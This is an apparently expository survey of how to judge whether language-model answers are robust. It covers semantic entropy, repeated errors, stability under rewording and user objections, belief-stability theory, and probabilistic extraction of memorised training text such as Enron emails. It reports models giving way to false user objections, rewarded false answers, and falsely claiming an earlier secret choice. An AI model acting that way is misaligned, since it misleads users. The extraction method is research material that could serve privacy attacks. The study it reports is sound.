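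Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning, false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward, and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception. A single sample can look the same in all these cases, but the causes differ, and the researchers argue that each needs its own remedy.

Confabulations and robust falsehoods differ in degree. A false answer that appears in 97 of 100 samples still changes with the seed, but rarely enough to count as robust at a threshold of 0.95.

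According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, one common explanation for confabulation is that training rewards fluent answers more than it rewards declining to answer. A model that lacks the information then produces a plausible answer at random.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues detect likely confabulations by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" imply each other as answers to a question about Australia's capital, though "Canberra" implies nothing without the question.

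Suppose ten samples contain these made-up answers:

| Group | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra." (3), "It's Canberra." (2), "The capital is Canberra." (1) | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney." (2), "It's Sydney." (1) | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne." (1) | 0.1 |

With P(c) as the share of group c, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 \approx 0.90$$

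It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and about 2.30 if all ten meant different things.

If answers were not grouped by meaning, harmless differences in wording would count as uncertainty. A model that names Canberra in all ten samples, but uses one wording five times, another three times and a third twice, has an entropy of 1.03 over the exact texts. A model that gives one-word answers, six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, has a text entropy of only 0.90, so it looks more certain even though it names three cities. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, so the first is correctly rated more certain.

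The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the counts of six and three were swapped, so that Sydney was the most common answer, the entropy would still be 0.90, and if all ten samples named Sydney, it would be 0.

This simple version counts samples, so it works on models that provide only text. The researchers' standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, and the two performed similarly. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether one answer implied another. Requiring answers to imply each other can separate answers that a reader would treat as the same. When the researchers asked for the launch date of a British satellite television service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

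Ten samples are also few, so from an entropy of 0 we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the answer's probability is above 0.74. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 but used top-k and top-p truncation, which can remove rare alternatives.

For longer texts, the researchers broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Regenerating a sentence would not have worked, because the new sentence might have been about the person's family instead of their job, and the entropy would have been high even if both facts were right.

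Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The models, including LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old.

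### False answers that repeat

The 2024 average covers errors of every kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary across samples from errors that repeat. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same as that answer. They tested several detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of scores across the models and question sets, on the same scale as before.

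| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| That probe combined with one on another model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method when the errors varied, but it was close to useless or worse when they repeated. It can score below 0.5 because repeated errors have almost no entropy while some correct answers vary, which makes the errors look more certain. This failure follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. The lower scores of the other methods are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them.

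These models date from 2024 and gave short answers without long reasoning, so the exact scores may not hold for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The blind spot applies to any model, with or without long reasoning, because the entropy is 0 whenever every sample has the same meaning.

Tan, Sun and colleagues also counted errors in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. Resampling therefore exposes a smaller share of the errors in larger models. Some of the repeated errors would probably vary at temperature 1. An answer with a probability of 0.83 at temperature 0.5 may have only 0.60 at temperature 1, as in the Canberra example, yet all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 would still give that answer about 6 per cent of the time.

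Asking a different model is more useful than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The cross-model probe in the table uses this difference.

A safety check based on agreement between sampled answers misses errors that the model makes every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety check in medical work, alongside other safeguards such as having the model draw on approved documents. This check would block an answer when the model wavers between two doses, but not when it gives the same wrong dose every time.

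A false answer can be robust even when the model has the information to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They chose questions that the model answered correctly in one greedy reply and five samples at temperature 0.5. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the greedy answer became wrong. They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and semantic entropy.

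Between 10 and 40 per cent of these errors were above the certainty threshold, which the researchers set to best separate right answers from wrong ones. These high-certainty errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. Of those that the model Mistral 7B made on trivia questions in either of two settings, 28 per cent occurred in both, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen errors.

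Answers classed as "certain" were not always robust to resampling. In one test of Mistral 7B, an answer counted as certain if its first-token probability exceeded 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors did. An answer just above that threshold would change in nearly half of all samples. The result for the instruction-tuned version is more worrying, because about a fifth of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. Resampling would seldom reveal those errors, even though the model had answered the same questions correctly in their original form.

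Simhi and colleagues left out errors that a model makes because it has learned something false, so their figures don't cover all confident mistakes. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by both certainty and whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but the frequency of an answer is evidence only about certainty.

### Training that concentrates the answers

The contrast between the two versions of Mistral fits what is known about training after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to match the probabilities of text in its training data. Later training often rewards outputs that people rate highly, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that this shifts the next-token probabilities away from those learned from the data and towards those that earn more reward.

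In a common version of this training, a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. If $P_0(y)$ is the old probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_u P_0(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}}$$

Suppose the old model names Canberra with probability 0.60 and Sydney with 0.25, and the raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If Sydney earns a reward of 4β and every other answer earns 0, Sydney's probability rises to about 0.95 and Canberra's falls to 0.04. The false answer has become robust, though the model has received no evidence for it. Canberra would also have become robust without new evidence if the raters had rewarded that answer for its confident tone and not checked it.

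Feedback can also carry information about what is true. Raters who look up the answer pass on what they find, and a program that checks arithmetic rewards only correct results. Hofweber and colleagues note that human feedback connects a model to what the raters believe, which may be false. If an answer becomes more frequent after training, the cause could be checked facts, mistaken raters or a preference for a decisive style, and the samples look the same in each case. Later training doesn't always ruin calibration. OpenAI trained o1-preview extensively after pretraining, and the model's answer frequencies still roughly matched its accuracy.

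### Frequency as a degree of belief

Some researchers estimate a model's confidence in an answer, which philosophers call its credence, from how often the model gives that answer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates this practice with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If a model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that it is about 95 per cent confident in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer that its confidence in Fincher is about 40 per cent.

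Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in statements about the world, not just in statements about which token comes next, which counts against reading "confidence" as shorthand for a token's probability. They also aim to build models that are honest about their own confidence, which doesn't fit reading the word as a useful number that engineers have tuned to match accuracy, with no claim about the model's inner state. Nor does that reading fit their warning that a model could appear calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, since the warning makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own that the imitation could misrepresent.

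Such claims could all be false if read literally. Probes can use a model's hidden states to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so those states contain information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information need not take the form of belief, and that a belief need not come in degrees. They consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

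Even if models have credences, frequency may not measure them. With top-p sampling at p = 0.3, the model that named Fincher 40 times in 100 would name him every time, assuming the first token settles the name. Yet any credence would presumably be encoded in the model's weights, which the sampling settings don't change. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, which removes this distortion. But they know of no mechanism that would make a model with a credence of 40 per cent in an answer give that answer 40 times in 100.

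People don't normally vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that Australia's capital is Canberra, and wants to be right, will answer Canberra every time. Varied answers don't have to reflect doubt, either. A model asked to name any film director might name Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times, when any of them would be a correct answer.

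Hofweber and colleagues, writing shortly before Keeling and Street, identify a model's credence in a statement with its conditional rate of assent, which leaves out evasive replies. Because this makes the tendency to assent the strength of belief that the model reveals, the account needs no mechanism linking a hidden credence to the answers. They argue that a model's internal states count as beliefs only if truth is their standard of correctness. Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't supply that standard, but later training that rewards truthfulness can. They limit the account to models that can't lie, since a liar's assent doesn't reveal what it believes.

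Keeling and Street reject definitions of this form because they ignore replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the statement. They see no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into one number.

The definition also fits yes-or-no questions better than the Fincher example. In Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example, the model called "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" each correct with a probability above 0.9. As credences in competing answers, these probabilities are incoherent because they sum to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that, since they treat coherence as a standard that a believer may fail to meet. But a definition based on assent would then attribute to the model a very strong belief in "Volvo Buses", an answer it almost never generated. So even if the definition is right, the share of samples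 that name Fincher need not be the model's credence that Fincher directed the film.

Someone can decide whether to trust an answer without settling the dispute over whether the model believes anything. If answers that appear in 95 per cent of samples have been right 95 per cent of the time on similar questions, the frequency is a good guide to how likely an answer is to be right.

### The game of twenty questions

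In some cases, the frequency of an answer doesn't reflect uncertainty about any fact. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object and a person tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The person gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits them.

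Suppose a model's answers in a game of Twenty Questions have established that the object is small, made of metal and found in most homes. The model might then name a key with probability 0.40, a spoon with 0.35 and a coin with 0.25. Two regenerations would name different objects about 66 per cent of the time. The model hadn't picked an object beforehand, so 0.40 isn't its confidence that it had picked a key. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which the players agree on no object and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

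Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that this follows from the design of a chatbot that sees only the visible conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits both a key and a spoon, and the person asks whether people eat with the object. A player who had picked the key must say no, and one who had picked the spoon must say yes. But the chatbot's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its probabilities of yes and no are the same whichever object it had picked. The proof doesn't rule out a model that uses the same object in every game, because its weights could fix the object without any memory.

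Greedy decoding can hide a model's lack of commitment to an object. The model should name the same object each time the person regenerates the last reply, but it may have named a different one if asked a few questions earlier. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this by asking models to secretly pick one of ten candidates. After each question, the researchers asked in a copy of the conversation which candidate the model had picked, so as not to disturb the main game. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the service allowed it. The named candidate changed at least once in 94 to 100 per cent of games, depending on the model and the type of candidate. GPT-4o changed it in 23 per cent of turns when the candidates were things and 43 per cent when they were numbers, yet a check by another model found no contradictions in its answers.

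When a chatbot names a spoon, its claim to have had the spoon in mind from the start is therefore false, even though a spoon fits every clue. The claim is a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense if the object changes with the random seed, and a robust falsehood if greedy decoding returns the spoon every time.

Despite these results, language models may still be able to keep a secret. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible text. Many reasoning models could write down an object in their reasoning before their first reply, but standard chat services have discarded that reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues found that retaining the reasoning is enough, in principle, for a model to keep a secret. They also built agents with a small private memory that did this more efficiently.

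A model can answer ordinary factual questions consistently even if the object it names in the guessing game changes between regenerations. In the game, many objects are equally acceptable until the model names one, and only the conversation narrows them down. The question of France's capital has one right answer, which appears many times in the training data, so a model can name Paris in every regeneration without remembering an earlier choice.

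## Stability under rewording and challenge

Regenerating a reply uses the same prompt. In ordinary use, people also word the same question differently, ask it in other languages and argue with the answer. Each of these changes the prompt, which can change the answer's probability.

### Spread within a wording and change between wordings

The table gives the probability that three invented models answer "Canberra" to two wordings of the same question.

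| Model | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Which city is Australia's capital?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 (always answers Sydney) |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Model A always gives one answer to the first prompt and a contradictory answer to the second, so resampling either prompt alone would never reveal the contradiction. Model B's answers vary from sample to sample, but rewording the question doesn't change how often it is right. A small spread for one prompt therefore doesn't imply stability under rewording, or vice versa.

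The two kinds of variation add up in a simple way. Let $p_w$ be the probability of a correct answer to wording w, and μ the average of $p_w$ over a set of wordings. If each of two samples uses a wording picked at random from the set, the chance that exactly one of them is correct is

$$2\mu(1-\mu) = 2\,\text{mean}\big[p_w(1-p_w)\big] + 2\,\text{Var}(p_w)$$

The first term on the right is the chance that two answers sampled from the same wording disagree, and the second is the extra disagreement that rewording causes. All of model A's disagreement comes from rewording, while all of model B's occurs between samples of the same wording.

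### The average and the worst case

Researchers can combine the results for several wordings of a question by taking their average or their minimum. Suppose a model always answers nine of ten wordings correctly and never answers the tenth correctly. Its average probability of a correct answer is 0.9, and its minimum is 0. If it answered each wording correctly with probability 0.9, the average would be the same, but the minimum would be 0.9.

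The average shows how often someone who picks one of the ten wordings at random will get the right answer. The minimum shows whether people can count on the right answer whichever wording they use. With a threshold of 0.8, the first model passes on the average but fails on the minimum, because someone who uses the tenth wording will never get the right answer.

The average depends on how common each wording is. If 40 per cent of people use the tenth wording, only 60 per cent of people get the right answer. The minimum does not depend on how common the wordings are, so one that hardly anybody uses can bring it down to 0. Testing more wordings can lower the minimum but not raise it. The minimum is also easy to underestimate from small samples. If ten wordings each have a true probability of 0.9 and a researcher draws eight samples of each, the lowest observed rate will be 75 per cent or less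 about 87 per cent of the time.

### How often paraphrases change the result

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues had a language model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical tests. They discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or failed automatic checks that the meaning was preserved. Human reviewers of about 1,250 question-paraphrase pairs agreed with the checks 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

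Accuracy averaged over the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, but results for individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent both with the original wordings and when the researchers took the most frequent label across all the wordings of each question. The two methods gave different labels on 23.1 per cent of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

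A model's replies to different wordings of the same question received conflicting labels for up to 47 per cent of the questions in a test. The labels for factual questions included "not attempted", so not all of these conflicts were between right and wrong answers. Qwen3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47 per cent of the SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1 per cent correctly, so most of its conflicts must have been between wrong answers and refusals.

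That study used deterministic decoding, so it couldn't compare rewording with resampling. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison three months later. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, with five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. In the exception, the model got only about 1 per cent of the questions right, so its correctness could hardly vary. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2 per cent of the time across different wordings and 6.6 per cent of the time within the same wording, so rewording accounted for about three fifths of the disagreement between differently worded attempts.

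The same study adapts pass@k and pass^k to wordings. Access@5 is the probability that at least one of five differently worded attempts succeeds, and Reliable@5 is the probability that all five do. In the example with ten wordings, half of all groups of five leave out the one that fails, so Reliable@5 is 0.5. Using five different wordings instead of sampling one wording five times raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A pass^k measured on a single prompt therefore tends to overstate the model's reliability for people who ask the question in their own words.

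Two models with the same average can also differ on these measures. Faghih and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when results were averaged over wordings. But LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. LLaMA-3 is therefore the better choice if every attempt has to succeed, and LLaMA-3.1 is better if a user can recognise a wrong answer and ask again.

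### Why studies disagree about wording

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the effect of wording has been exaggerated and that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. On a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates when a rigid scoring rule compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model read the full replies and judged them by meaning.

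However, the results for individual questions were less steady. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73 per cent of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. They take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but at least one template changed the verdict on the other 27 per cent. All of those questions would count as "brittle" in the October study by Faghih and colleagues. The two groups' conclusions differ more than their results do, because Hua and colleagues emphasise total scores while Faghih and colleagues emphasise individual questions.

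The effect of rewording also depends on the kind of question. In the October study, the typical model had mixed results across wordings on 55 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, 37 per cent of the MMLU questions and 20 to 24 per cent of the problems in mathematics and tool use. The figure for SimpleQA was only 6 per cent, mainly because the models failed most of its questions in every wording. The human check by Hua and colleagues probably overstates stability for the same reason. In that check, 88 per cent of the SimpleQA verdicts never changed, but the model was GPT-4.1-mini, which answered about 16 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly in the July study, so many of the unchanged verdicts were probably "wrong" every time.

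Limiting the length of answers can make a model look more fragile. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of each of 900 questions and allowed the models only one token for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 59.1 to 45.9 per cent, and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7 to 60.3 per cent. Without this limit, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Most people don't restrict a chatbot to one token, so the results without the limit are closer to ordinary use.

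Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent across paraphrases. Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in every wording for all six sizes of Qwen3. On MMLU, it lowered average accuracy by only 3.0 points but lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. In WikiProfile, formal and conversational questions had similar pass rates, which fits the general pattern of steady overall scores. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be more consistent.

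### The same question in another language

Translation changes every word of a prompt. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models about facts such as capitals, occupations and citizenship in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Each model answered ten times per fact and language at temperature 0.8, and ten more at 1.2. Another model translated the answers into English so that Manev could compare how often each one appeared.

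The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two languages give the same answers equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. If P and Q are the two sets of answer frequencies, M is their average and H is entropy with base-2 logarithms, the distance is

$$\sqrt{H(M) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}$$

The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It was also 0.13 for capitals, but about 0.40 for occupations and cities of origin.

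Manev deliberately chose kinds of facts that can have several right answers, so these distances don't measure errors. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, was both a Soviet and a French citizen, so a model could name different countries in different languages and be right each time. Telling Gemma 3 12B in English to answer like a typical person from Bulgaria, Germany or Spain usually moved its answers closer to those it gave in that country's language. This suggests that the prompt's language partly determines which of several stored answers the model gives.

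Chance also contributes to the distances. If a model gives each of two answers half the time in both languages, but ten samples happen to split six to four in one language and four to six in the other, the distance is 0.17. Each sample also used one of five templates at random, so the spread within a language comes from both rewording and resampling. The pattern was similar at both temperatures, which suggests that the differences between languages aren't just noise. Comparing two batches of samples in the same language would show how much of the distance is due to chance.

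### Answers that change when a user objects

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. They started with 1,500 factual questions and tested each model only on those it answered correctly in two wordings. A scripted user then argued for one false answer over up to four turns, using contradiction, confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. The models ran at temperature 0. Once a model had accepted the false answer, the researchers asked the question again, both in the same conversation and in a new one.

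| Model | Questions kept | Accepted the false answer | Then correct in the same conversation | Then correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B abandoned right answers about equally often, but R1-Distill-Qwen always returned to the right answer, while Llama usually didn't. The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the final question was worded differently. A controlled test on 46 of Llama's failures kept the final question the same. Llama answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation and 42 times when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the argument. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in this test showed no statistically clear difference. Six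 larger models on outside services didn't benefit from a new conversation. After 87 such failures, they were right 79 times in the old conversation and 75 times in a new one.

Later turns can also weaken the effect of an objection. In another 47 cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 24 times immediately after yielding to an objection and 33 times after five neutral exchanges.

How often a model accepts a false answer also depends on the wording of the objection, just as an answer's probability depends on the prompt. Dutta and colleagues wrote 12 alternative objections, each a single message, and compared them with a standard contradiction. On average, three models accepted the false answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often under the alternatives. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the acceptance rate under individual alternatives ranged from 22 points below the rate under the standard contradiction to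 8 points above it.

### Leitgeb's stability theory of belief

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a notion of belief that is stricter than high probability. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes one version, the Humean thesis, on which people believe the propositions whose probability stays high given anything they don't disbelieve. With r as the threshold, usually at least one half, a person believes X if and only if

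$$P(X \mid Y) > r \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ that the person does not disbelieve and that has } P(Y) > 0$$

Two people can give a statement the same probability but differ in how stable it is. Suppose the most specific thing each believes about Australia's capital is that it is Canberra or Sydney, and the threshold for belief is one half.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Another city | Canberra or Sydney | Same, if it isn't Canberra |
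|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Second person | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Both people allow that the capital may not be Canberra. Supposing it isn't, the first person's probability for "Canberra or Sydney" is 0.35 / 0.55, which is still above one half. The second person's is 0.10 / 0.30, which is below one half, so the second person's belief fails Leitgeb's test.

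The theory also blocks Kyburg's lottery paradox. The probability that ticket 1 will lose falls from 0.999 to 0.5 on the supposition that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, so someone who hasn't ruled out any ticket doesn't believe ticket 1 will lose.

Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high credence, and *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) also rejects the stability requirement. Testing for stability can still be useful for describing language models, even if stability is the wrong standard for what people ought to believe.

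Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned the test into a score. They used probes on the hidden states of 12 models to estimate whether each model treated a statement as true, false or neither. For a statement P that the model treats as true, the score is the share of the other statements x, leaving out those it treats as false, for which P stays above the threshold on the supposition of x:

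$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } P(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

Probing sentences of the form "Given x, P" gave an estimate of the conditional probability. The threshold t was the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classed as true. Because there are three classes, t can be as low as one third, which is less strict than Leitgeb's condition. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicine uses.

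Dies and colleagues tested whether the score predicts behaviour by pairing statements with similar probabilities but different stability, then challenging the model's judgment of each statement three times. The model's support for its first judgment changed more on average for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay wholly above zero in only 11 combinations and included zero in 24, so the evidence is weaker than the first count suggests. The measure counted increases in support as well as decreases, so it doesn't show how often the model gave way.

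### Where the analogy holds

Leitgeb's condition, like a worst-case test of a language model, requires a probability to stay above a threshold in every case in a given range. For a model, the cases are the texts that someone might add to the prompt.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A paraphrase adds no information, so a model's answer should survive it on any theory of belief. An objection tells the model only that the user has made a claim. Someone with a stable belief that the capital is Canberra would keep it on learning that a user says it is Sydney, since the two are compatible. Leitgeb's condition doesn't require the belief to survive the supposition that the capital is Sydney, because the person disbelieves that. A model that gives way to a bare assertion has in effect treated the assertion as true, when it has learned only that the user made it.

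For Leitgeb, the probability of Canberra must also be a weighted average of its probability if Y is true and its probability if Y is false. The probabilities a model gives after three different prompts needn't meet this requirement, so a high probability for the bare question doesn't limit how far an objection can lower it. Leitgeb's stability condition also relates probabilities at a single time, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that meeting it at two times doesn't guarantee that someone keeps the belief in between. This matters less for a chatbot, because its weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation and only the prompt grows.

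### Whether such an answer is robust

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra in 99 per cent of samples, but switches to Sydney whenever a user says "I think that's wrong". The answer is robust for the bare question but not for the longer prompt that includes the objection. This weakness doesn't affect a person who asks only once, but it matters to the many people who argue with chatbots.

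It is clearer to call an answer robust for a stated prompt, and to report separately which rewordings and objections it survives, than to reserve "robust" for answers that also survive objections. Nobody can test every objection, and some objections should succeed.

Dutta and colleagues found that a method designed only to make answers resist change can discard valid corrections. They tested a rule that, whenever a model changes its answer, asks the question again in two new conversations and returns the result if the two agree. Over 200 cases, the rule reduced the number in which a false answer persisted from 2 to 0. In a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was right, it reduced the number of correct final answers from 163 to 0, because the new conversations left out the correction. A test of stability should therefore include good objections as well as bad ones. For example,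 a model trained only on data from before the 2022 World Cup final should keep naming France as the most recent winner if a user merely says "Are you sure?", but should switch to Argentina if the user supplies a report of the match.

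## How high the probability must be for different claims

A model that answers Canberra in 60 per cent of its samples tends to give the right capital of Australia, but a teacher shouldn't use it to mark a geography test. If another model stated a private person's home address in just 1 per cent of its samples, that person would have good reason to complain. No single threshold works for all these cases, and the definition of robustness doesn't set one, so anyone who makes a claim has to choose a threshold that suits that claim.

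### Tending, relying and leaking

The claim "the model tends to say F" is accurate only if F has a probability above 0.5. On an open question, the most common answer may have a probability of only 0.3. It is then accurate to say that the model gives this answer more often than any other, but not that it tends to give it.

"Users can rely on the model for F" needs a probability that depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth G to the user and a wrong one costs L. Acting on the answer pays off on average if

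$$pG-(1-p)L>0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the probability threshold is 0.5. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.99. The threshold is lower for a user who can check the answer before acting on it.

If many people ask, "the model can leak F" is true even when the probability per sample is very small. A passage that appears in one sample in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million requests. This makes it hard to establish that the model doesn't leak F. To keep the chance of even one copy in a million requests below 5 per cent, the probability per sample must be below about one in 20 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take nearly 60 million samples without a copy.

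### Extracting memorised text

Researchers have worked out the leaking case in most detail for memorised text, meaning passages of training data that a model can reproduce. In the usual test, called discoverable extraction, a researcher splits a training passage in two, gives the model the beginning, and checks whether greedy decoding returns the exact ending.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples contain at least one exact copy with probability at least p. Let $p_z$ be the probability that a single sample is an exact copy. The chance of at least one copy is pass@k with n in place of k, so the passage qualifies if

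$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$$

Moving the terms around gives $(1-p_z)^n \le 1-p$. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by $\ln(1-p_z)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of samples needed:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage. In one of their examples, they gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Each of the next 36 tokens of the original was the model's most probable choice, but the one after that was only its second choice. Greedy decoding took the first choice and never returned to the original. Top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1 sometimes drew the second choice, and every remaining token of the original was then the most probable again. The whole ending appeared in 16.2 per cent of samples. With $p_z$ = 0.162, the formula gives 17 samples for a 95 per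 cent chance of at least one copy, and 4 samples for an even chance.

The formula can also be solved for the single-sample probability, which turns each choice of n and p into an ordinary threshold:

$$\tau = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

For an even chance of at least one copy, the probability τ of a copy in each sample must be 0.5 with one sample, about 0.07 with ten and about 0.0007 with a thousand. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular n or p, because a developer might tolerate the extraction of a stock phrase but not of a phone number. They suggest that a developer could estimate how many requests an attacker can make and ensure that extraction would take more.

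They applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the models' training data, and calculated $p_z$ from the token probabilities instead of drawing samples. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 per cent from Pythia 12B. With unlimited top-k samples, the shares rose to 9.04 and 16.07 per cent. The shares can't rise further because top-k sampling cannot produce a passage containing a token outside the 40 most probable.

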